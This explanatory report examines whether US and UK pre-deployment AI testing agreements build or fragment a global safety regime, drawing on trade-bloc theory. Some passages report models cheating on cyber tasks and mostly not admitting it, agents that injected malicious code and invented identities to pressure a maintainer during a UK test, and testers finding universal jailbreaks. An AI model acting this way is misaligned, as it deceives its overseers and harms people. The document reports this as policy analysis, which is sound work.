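# Do bilateral testing agreements between AI developers and governments build or fragment a global AI safety regime?

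## Background: government testing of AI models and the trade debate over bilateral deals

Government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom examine some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models before their developers release them. They work under voluntary testing agreements, each a contract or memorandum in which one developer gives one government's testers access to its models. These separate deals might grow into a general system for checking advanced AI, or they might get in the way of one. Trade economists have argued since the early 1990s over the similar question of whether trade deals among a few countries lead towards open trade for everyone or away from it.

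### What governments test, and why

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training process adjusts these numbers automatically, using an enormous body of text, code and images, until the model performs well. The most advanced models, called frontier models, can write software, answer research-level science questions and work through long computer tasks without supervision. Because these abilities come from training rather than from a programmer's instructions, even the developer cannot list them in advance, and finding them requires testing the model.

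Who can test an AI model depends on how its developer distributes it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. Most of the strongest models are closed, so an outside body needs the developer's consent to test them before release (pre-deployment testing).

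The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of Britain's testing body, gave several reasons for a state to want developers' consent to testing. Developers ran their own tests, but to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also required information that governments guard closely. For example, a tester has to know what good advice would look like to judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a chemical weapon. The document added that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it well.

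Testing a model before release gives its developer a chance to fix weak safeguards first. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testers and companies using test findings to make such fixes. After release, the model may have millions of users, and no one can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Much of the testing concerns misuse, above all help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. For cyberattacks, testers build a simulated computer network, called a "cyber range", and have the model try to break into it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports results from the hardest range the institute has built. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, by routes the designers had not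 planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until April. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold, looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

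Testers also look for signs that people could lose control of a model. The British founding document lists a model deceiving its human operators, copying itself and adapting to attempts to intervene. Some of this behaviour already appears on a small scale. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one UK AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

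None of these tests can prove a model safe. The founding document said that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities, and it ruled out certifying any system as "safe" or taking responsibility for release decisions. Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, under tighter internet controls and live monitoring. This work takes skilled staff and secure computers, which is one reason a government without them might care about what another government's testers find.

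### UK AISI and CAISI

UK AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised tests before and after release and announced partnerships with the United States and Singapore. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work would not change, though the 2023 plan had listed biased outputs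 among the things to test for. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It relied on companies' invitations because it has no legal power to make them share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced an American counterpart the same week, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Within about a year the institute had signed agreements with leading developers and tested a new model before release. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from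 U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave CAISI the separate job of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By October the agency had been renamed again, as shown in the heading of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and the duties listed on that page are almost word for word those of 2025. This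 report uses the simpler name CAISI, under which the agency signed its May agreements.

Although the US has the larger AI industry, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also had trouble keeping a director. One left within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The director of NIST has filled in since. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain systems. In the autumn, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted closer control of CAISI and that three senior CAISI officials would move there. According to the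 Associated Press story that ABC News carried, some critics feared political editing of the centre's results, while others thought the move might bring it more prominence and money.

### Bhagwati's question

A tariff is a tax on imports. Governments can lower tariffs for everyone or only for chosen partners. A bilateral agreement has two parties, while a multilateral agreement sets common terms for a large membership. A preferential agreement gives its members better terms than other countries get. Suppose a country taxes all imported cars at 10 per cent, then signs a deal that lets one partner's cars in free. The partner's carmakers now have a preference, because cars from every other country are still taxed at 10 per cent.

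The main multilateral body is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has administered the common rules of world trade since 1995. It grew out of a 1947 treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its members promise to treat one another equally under the most-favoured-nation rule, but preferential agreements are allowed as an exception.

For decades, economists mainly asked whether a country would gain by joining a preferential trade agreement. Jacob Viner showed in 1950 that it might or might not. Baldwin (2008), in *Big-Think Regionalism*, traces how economists began to worry about the trading system as a whole. North American governments turned to large preferential deals in the late 1980s, and in December 1990 the worldwide GATT talks broke down for four years. In 1991 the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati framed the question in the words the field has used ever since,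 asking whether trade blocs serve as "building blocks of, rather than stumbling blocks to, GATT-wide free trade".

A deal is a building block if it makes a general agreement more likely, and a stumbling block if it makes one less likely. A deal can be excellent for the two countries that sign it and still be a stumbling block if it leaves them with less reason to negotiate with others.

Economists disagreed about regional trade deals from the start. Paul Krugman feared that they would upset the balance of interests that held the GATT together. Lawrence Summers thought that sensible regional deals were as likely to speed up general liberalisation as to slow it down. *Preferential Trade Agreement Policies for Development*, a World Bank handbook, sets out the optimists' arguments. The first is momentum, the idea that opening a market to a few partners shifts domestic politics and so makes it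 easier to open the market to the rest.

The argument remains unsettled after more than thirty years of work, partly because the theory gives different answers under different assumptions. *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, a survey of the models, covers two common kinds of bloc. In a free trade area, members drop tariffs among themselves but each keeps its own tariffs on outsiders. In a customs union, they also adopt a single outside tariff. The survey classes free trade areas as stumbling blocks in transition but building blocks in the long run, and customs unions the other way round. The verdict can therefore depend on a fairly technical design choice and on the time horizon.

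Design also matters for outsiders. Murray Kemp and Henry Wan proved in 1976 that two countries can abolish the tariffs between them without harming anyone, provided they adjust their outside tariffs to keep trade with the rest of the world the same. Baldwin notes that real agreements do not work this way, but the theorem shows that a preference need not hurt outsiders and that the damage comes from the terms of the deal.

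The historical record is also hard to interpret. Baldwin thinks Summers was closer to the truth, since the GATT talks finished in 1994 and cut barriers deeply while regional deals were spreading. But he writes that this happened "despite, or even because of" those deals, which leaves open the central question of whether they hindered the talks or helped them. We can't observe how the talks would have gone without the North American agreements. Studies of individual tariffs provide better evidence of cause and effect. *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* used detailed data on American tariffs and found that preferential agreements had directly held back the country's multilateral tariff cuts. This finding supports the pessimists, though it comes from one country.

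Bhagwati became more pessimistic. In a passage from his 2008 book, reproduced in *Strong Words from Bhagwati about Preferential Trade* (2008), he counted more than 350 preferential agreements reported to the WTO and wrote that politicians had signed them without coordination, mistakenly believing that they were advancing free trade. The Council on Foreign Relations, where he was a senior fellow, summarised the book as arguing that such deals make global agreements harder to reach. His criticism therefore applies even to deals signed in good faith.

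### Building and fragmenting in AI testing

Trade economists can measure tariffs as percentages, but AI testing has no comparable measure. Testing agreements also differ from trade treaties because one party is a company. Applying Bhagwati's question to these agreements therefore requires different criteria. They build a global safety regime if more governments get usable evidence about more models under common rules, and fragment it if access, methods or findings divide along national lines.

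Evidence is usable if it reaches a government in time to act on, with enough detail to show how the testers got it. If the US government keeps a finding to itself, the Canadian government can't use it. Common rules do not require a treaty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which CAISI founded in November 2024, brings together government bodies from ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list of testing practices that the network had published. The list is a step towards common methods, but it does not give any member access to a model.

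Access can also move in the opposite direction from methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and UK AISI regained access after 17 days. Findings can also become fragmented while access widens. CAISI gained three new agreements in May 2026, which a simple count of agreements would record as progress, but by August Congress was asking what had happened to CAISI's reports.

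The test also needs a baseline, because the effect of a deal depends on what would have happened without it. The trade record is hard to interpret for the same reason. If no government would otherwise see the model before release, even an exclusive deal adds evidence that would not exist without it, but if governments could realistically have reached a general agreement instead, the same deal may have done some harm.

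## What a testing agreement contains, and how it differs from a trade treaty

### From signature to result

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced the first American testing agreements, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but FedScoop pointed out that the memoranda went further by letting the government review the models themselves.

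British testing also depends on consent, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary cooperation with both institutes.

NIST has described the terms of the American agreements in two short announcements, neither of which reproduces an agreement. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which covers the 2024 memoranda, lists access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. It doesn't define "major", so an outsider cannot tell whether a cheaper version of an existing model counts. It also doesn't give a minimum number of days for testing before release. Two days might be enough to run a set of automated questions, but would leave the developer little time to fix whatever the testers found.

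NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, gives more detail on the depth of access. It says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model with its safeguards on will usually refuse to help with a nerve agent, for example, so testers can't tell whether it is capable of helping. Although developers frequently provide this access, CAISI may have no right to require it. The announcement also doesn't mention access to a model's parameters or training data, so it is unclear whether testers can examine a model's internals or only send it questions and read the answers.

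The May agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST describes CAISI's role as leading unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably do most of the classified work. They take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. A developer that signs with CAISI is therefore opening its model to many US government agencies.

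The developer receives the testers' feedback and decides what to change. In 2024 the American institute planned to give this feedback "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart, and the two institutes had a separate memorandum on developing a common approach to testing. The May 2026 announcement does not mention Britain. The collaboration may have continued, but the newer published terms contain no promise of it.

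The stated purpose has shifted as well. The 2024 announcement mentioned research "across a range of risk areas" and ways to reduce those risks. CAISI has since renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The plan assigned CAISI to work with developers to protect American businesses from AI security risks such as hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. By May 2026 the agreements were also meant to keep the government informed about "the state of international AI competition". A government that tests models partly to track that competition has a reason to withhold some results, even from allies.

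Little of this work reaches the public. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, but its announcement names none of the models and gives no findings. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data. NIST does list an assessment of GLM-5.2 on CAISI's page, but that is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI could test without anyone's consent. UK AISI, by comparison, has published results for named OpenAI models, including the cyber range runs on GPT-6 Astra. A third government looking for usable evidence about an American model may therefore find more of it from UK AISI than from CAISI.

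### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a separate route for the government to examine new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The classified process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

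The order does not mention CAISI or its agreements. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and lists the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, only among several bodies to consult. Its classified process covers only cyber abilities, while CAISI's brief also includes biological and chemical weapons. Neither the order nor the NIST announcements explain whether a developer that has completed one review can skip the other.

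Officials finished the framework by the deadline, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), but the White House did not publish it. According to The Next Web, the cyber benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not, and the administration has chosen to keep it private. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

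Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on meetings at the White House. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase, and leaves out open models. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit staff access and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testers would then see roughly what customers will get, but a serious flaw found at that stage is harder to fix.

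Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the briefing on 4 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that weren't invited were told nothing officially. Fortune (2026) reported a fear among smaller and open-source developers that rules discussed with so few firms would entrench the largest ones. Allies are in much the same position because only participating companies receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Whether the framework stops a developer from sharing a model with other governments is an open question, according to Conner. The White House asked developers in September to hold new models back from UK AISI for a time, but that request does not show what the framework contains.

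The agreements and the framework have different legal origins, but in practice they have moved closer together, and much the same people may be behind the reviews under both. Reuters relayed a report that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House will report to them. The order also requires the NSA's director to consult the holders of those two posts before deciding that a model is covered.

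### Access for testing and access for cyber defence

The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", who receive it before the public. It does not fix a date for general release. Press reports, including Forlini's, often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

Trusted partners receive the model to use it. A bank could run it over its own software to find and repair weak points before criminals have an equally strong tool. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse where industry and government coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq,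 the order effectively gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

| | CAISI testing agreement | Government review under the order | Trusted-partner access under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure a model's abilities and risks | Measure cyber abilities and decide whether the model is covered | Let defenders repair weaknesses early |
| Who gets the model | CAISI and other agencies | Several federal agencies | Organisations chosen by the developer and the government together |
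| When | Before and after release, with no published minimum | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | After the government and before the public |
| What is public | A summary of the terms | The order, but not the benchmarks, threshold or framework | The purpose, but in August 2026 no list of partners |

Testers need a model with its safeguards off and enough freedom to attack it, while defenders, such as a hospital's security team, need a product that works on their own systems. A foreign government could have either kind of access without the other. Its central bank might use an early copy of a model to repair dozens of flaws without learning whether the model helps with biological weapons. Or the government's testers might find that the model is dangerous while its hospitals are still waiting for the public release.

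Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Even if they can, the order describes the role as promoting innovation and securing critical infrastructure, so the role would not by itself entitle a foreign institute to test anything. When an ally is reported to have "gained access" to an American model, that access may therefore improve the ally's protection without adding any evidence to a common safety regime.

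### What happens if a developer refuses

The 2024 memoranda are not binding, and the June order, by its own terms, authorises no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether the government might use the early review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. This effectively took both models off the market. Officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners and explained that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The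 general release came on 9 July, a day after news that the administration had approved it.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its case is fairly strong on OpenAI, which itself said why it had limited the launch. The think tank also claims that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but it bases this claim on timing. The Anthropic case is also a poor example of a penalty for refusing tests, because Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

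These events do show that a testing agreement gives a developer no protection from its home government. A company that turned CAISI down would still face officials who can keep its product off the market by other means. UK AISI has no comparable power over an American company. Both governments call their arrangements voluntary, but a developer would risk much more by refusing the American one.

### Comparison with a trade treaty

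Governments sign trade treaties with other governments. Each can promise to lower its tariffs because it sets them, and the promise covers every exporter in the partner country. A testing agreement covers only one company's models. Connecting ten countries through bilateral trade deals takes 45 treaties. Giving the ten members of the International Network access to the models of the five developers that have signed with CAISI would take 50 agreements, and each further developer would add ten. Trade economists' complaint that separate deals multiply and become costly and complicated therefore also applies to AI testing.

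The comparison between the signatories is less exact. When Britain and Japan sign a trade deal, a third government usually cannot stop Japanese cars from entering Britain. But the US government has legal power over OpenAI and its models, even though it is not a party to OpenAI's arrangement with UK AISI. Hub-and-spoke arguments, about the advantage a central party gains by dealing separately with each of the others, still apply, but the hub could be either the developer, which decides whom to invite, or its home government, which can overrule the developer. Arguments about insiders who resist a wider deal also still apply. Companies with a stake in a trade preference have to lobby their government to keep it, whereas a developer is itself a signatory and can decline to offer the same access to anyone else.

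Trade treaties also bind their members more tightly. A government that breaks one can face a formal dispute and eventually retaliatory tariffs. Businesses build factories expecting the terms to last, and then defend the treaty. A testing agreement attracts much less of this investment and support. CAISI rewrote its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic within two years, and according to the May 2026 announcement, its staff had drafted the terms to be flexible. Bilateral testing agreements are therefore less likely than trade treaties to lock countries into rival blocs, but also less likely to accumulate into a system. The parties could replace their memoranda with a common agreement without breaking any treaty, but a new administration can also drop what the last one built, including a practice of working with British testers.

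Secrecy makes the problem worse. Governments normally publish their trade treaties, down to the tariff on each type of product, so an excluded country can see exactly what others have received and ask for the same. A government that wants the terms OpenAI agreed with the United States has only two press releases to consult. Even if it were promised equal treatment, it could hardly enforce the promise, because it couldn't check whether another government was getting a model two weeks earlier or with fewer safeguards. The case for equal-treatment clauses still holds in principle, but it depends on a degree of openness that trade negotiators can mostly take for granted.

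The exchange between the parties is lopsided too. In a trade negotiation each side opens its market, and exporters push their own government to lower its tariffs in return. In a testing agreement the developer gives the government access to its most valuable product. It gets expert feedback, some benefit from secret knowledge that no company has, and, in the American case, a main point of contact in the government. Neither side offers anything like a tariff cut, and the agreement creates no group that would press for the next deal as exporters do. The optimists' momentum argument depends on such shifts in domestic politics, so it is much weaker here. Testing agreements may still build momentum in another way, because once a developer has built a secure way for one government to test its models, adding a second should take less work.

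Bargaining power still matters in testing agreements, as it does in trade, where a country with a large market gets better terms. A government can offer a developer skilled testers or classified expertise, and one that has neither must rely on its market or its laws. The United States and Britain have plenty to offer, while a small country without a testing institute has little, however much it might need the results.

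The largest difference is in what the deals produce. A trade preference can hurt outsiders because customers buy a limited number of cars, so a sale won by the favoured partner may be one another country loses. Many countries can use the same test results. If American testers discover that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, Canadian officials can use the finding as well as the Americans. An agreement between a developer and one government therefore doesn't automatically harm other countries.

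Testing requires skilled outside testers, engineers at the developer to support them, and time before a launch, all of which are limited. If one government uses most of these, another may get less access. The economists' worry about diversion therefore applies to access, though it mostly doesn't apply to test results.

Governments can also have good reasons to withhold a result. A detailed report on how to get round a model's safeguards would help an attacker, and developers could spoil a test by training their models on questions that became public. The June order also requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property. But these reasons apply mainly to the details. A government could often tell others which dangerous abilities it had found, how serious they were and whether the developer had fixed the problem, without revealing the method. The trade bloc in Kemp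 and Wan's theorem has to adjust its outside tariffs very precisely to leave outsiders no worse off. In AI testing, sending other governments a short summary before release would achieve much of the same result.

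## Added testing and displaced testing

### Viner's example of a good and a bad preference

A trade preference for one partner can save a country money or waste it, depending on which producers the partner's goods replace. *The Customs Union Issue* (Viner, 1950) calls the first case trade creation, in which a cheaper producer in the partner country replaces a costlier one at home. The second is trade diversion, in which buyers switch to the partner from an outside country that could make the goods for less.

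Suppose home producers make a machine for 120, producers in partner country B make it for 100, and producers in outside country C make it for 80. The home government first charges both countries' producers the same tariff, then abolishes it for B alone. The table shows the effect of this deal at two tariff levels.

| | Price from home | Price from B | Price from C | Buyers choose | Cost to the country |
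|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff of 50, no deal | 120 | 150 | 130 | Home | 120 |
| Tariff of 50, deal with B | 120 | 100 | 130 | B | 100 |
| Tariff of 30, no deal | 120 | 130 | 110 | C | 80 |
| Tariff of 30, deal with B | 120 | 100 | 110 | B | 100 |

A tariff of 50 keeps both foreign suppliers out until the deal lets B in. The country then pays 100 for a machine that used to cost 120, saving 20. With a tariff of 30, buyers were already importing from C before the deal. They paid 110, but 30 of that went to their own government, so the machine cost the country 80. After the deal, buyers pay B 100 and the government collects nothing. Buyers gain 10 and the government loses 30, so the country is 20 worse off.

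Diversion is easy to miss because buyers notice only that the price has fallen. Its cost depends on how much worse the new supplier is than the old one. In *Numerical example of trade creation and diversion*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the partner charges €105 and the rest of the world charges €100 plus a €10 tariff. Buyers switch to the partner here too, but the country loses only €5 a unit.

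### What a testing agreement can displace

A testing agreement adds testing if nobody would otherwise have examined the model. It displaces testing if it uses up scarce days before release, or the time of the developer's engineers, that another tester would have used. Displacement improves the testing only if the new tester makes better use of that time.

The tester who loses out may be outside government. Budd (2026) pointed out in *CAISI Letter* that leading developers regularly let independent research groups probe their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri see American non-profits as growing competition for UK AISI. An agreement can also displace the developer's own work, because an engineer who spends a week setting up secure access for a government can't spend that week on the model's safeguards.

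Displacement is less automatic in testing than in trade, because two testers can query the same closed model at the same time. They interfere with each other when the tests need engineers on call or a special secure site, and most of all when one government insists on finishing before another may start, as the White House did in September 2026. Each day of the first review then leaves the second tester one day less to test, unless the developer postpones the launch.

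Testers' own staff are also scarce. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the British science and technology ministry that runs it. CAISI has a much smaller budget, and its May 2026 agreements added three developers to the two it already had. Help from other agencies reduces its workload, but if CAISI's resources didn't grow with its commitments, some of the testing it promised the new developers may take time it would have spent on OpenAI and Anthropic.

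### How much a second tester finds

The value of a second tester depends on how much its tests differ from the first tester's. Suppose each of two testers has a 0.5 probability of finding a certain flaw in a model. If they work independently, the probability that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the probability that at least one finds it is 0.75. Out of 100 such flaws, the second tester would find about 25 that the first had missed. If they run identical tests, they succeed or fail together, so the second tester finds nothing new and the probability stays at 0.5.

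Real testers probably fall somewhere in between, even if they never speak to each other, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each tester has a 90 per cent chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10 per cent chance of finding any hard one. Each tester still finds half of all flaws on average, but together they find 99 per cent of the easy ones and only 19 per cent of the hard ones, or 59 flaws out of 100 instead of 75.

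The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much displacement is tolerable. Say the developer has a fixed number of days to offer, and splitting them between two independent testers lowers each one's chance of finding the flaw. The pair still does as well as one tester with all the days if each keeps a probability of about 0.29, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Each tester can therefore lose around two-fifths of its success rate before the second agreement does any net harm. Two testers with identical methods have no such margin, and any loss from splitting the time is a pure loss. (Repeating a test can still expose a mistake in the first run, which is one reason institutes sometimes test jointly.)

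FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Earlier chemistry tests consisted mostly of openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that could serve either a harmless or a dangerous purpose. Scale ran it on roughly 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A tester with only the older questions could easily have missed this and passed the same models. Because Scale keeps the questions private, another government can't simply repeat the test.

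### What CAISI and UK AISI have found

CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations and UK AISI has tested more than 30 models, but these totals aren't comparable because one model can go through several evaluations. Neither total measures how much testing the agreements have added. NIST's figure for CAISI combines tests done before and after release. The British figure includes some open-source models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and UK AISI could have tested those without an agreement.

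The British findings are easier to examine. UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack their models' biological-weapons safeguards and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. It also worked with Anthropic on a large data-poisoning study, which found that planting a small amount of corrupted material in a model's training data was enough to affect the trained model. An outside tester could hardly do that kind of research without a developer's help, so it may well be work that the relationship added.

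Vulnerability totals are hard to compare across exercises, though. In a separate exercise with the security company Grey Swan, UK AISI counted 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The two exercises evidently counted different things, so this total doesn't show that agents are a thousand times more dangerous than the models in the biosecurity work.

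Some of the most useful findings concern behaviour that testers weren't looking for. In the August 2026 incident, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The following month, UK AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks, on software that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Any government can use these results, because UK AISI named the developers and described what happened.

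There is much less evidence about repairs. Neither the UK government nor NIST said how many fixes developers had made, the former when it announced the trends report and the latter in its May 2026 announcement. One case is documented from discovery to repair. In its 2025 account of working with the two institutes, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

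CAISI's detailed public evaluations mostly concern Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported censorship and weak security in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI later put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published after the model became available but before its planned release for download, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Like the GLM-5.2 assessment, these evaluations didn't depend on the American testing agreements, so CAISI's most visible work would exist without them.

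Even this output has shrunk. In June Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI's assessments had been blocked and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. He also complained that its newer evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment came out between the two letters, but publication had stopped completely by November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

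UK AISI publishes more, but much of it is hard to act on. Its trends report combines results from many models over two years, so readers can't tell which results came from which model. Such results also go out of date quickly. UK AISI estimated in the same report that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

### What nobody can tell from this record

These findings don't show what would have happened without the agreements. OpenAI's own staff might have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws a week later, or a criminal might have found them first. An American test might have found the biosecurity jailbreaks anyway. The British agreements probably added testing, since no government had a standing body for testing frontier models before 2023, but how much they added is unknown.

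The two governments could estimate how much the second institute's testing adds by comparing their lists of flaws. Suppose each institute finds 40 flaws in the same model. If the lists are identical, the second institute has added nothing. If 20 flaws appear on both lists, each institute has found half of the other's flaws, as would be expected if they tested independently and each had a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. The model would then have about 80 flaws in total, of which the two institutes had found 60. This method, which biologists use to count wild animals, would underestimate the number of hard flaws that neither institute is good at finding. But the governments would need to publish only the length of each list and the number of flaws on both, and none of these numbers would help an attacker.

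Displacement is harder still to measure. Outsiders would need to know how many days each tester had with each model, which version the tester received, and which requests the developer refused. UK AISI lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026, which might allow a comparison if both governments disclosed what they found in the affected models. Such disclosure seems unlikely at the moment. The White House has declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

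### A deal that leaves outsiders no worse off

According to trade theory, a government can also avoid diversion by lowering its tariffs on countries outside the deal. In the machine example, the deal with B did harm because C still faced a tariff of 30. If the home government had cut that tariff to 15 at the same time, C's machines would have sold for 95 and buyers would have stayed with C.

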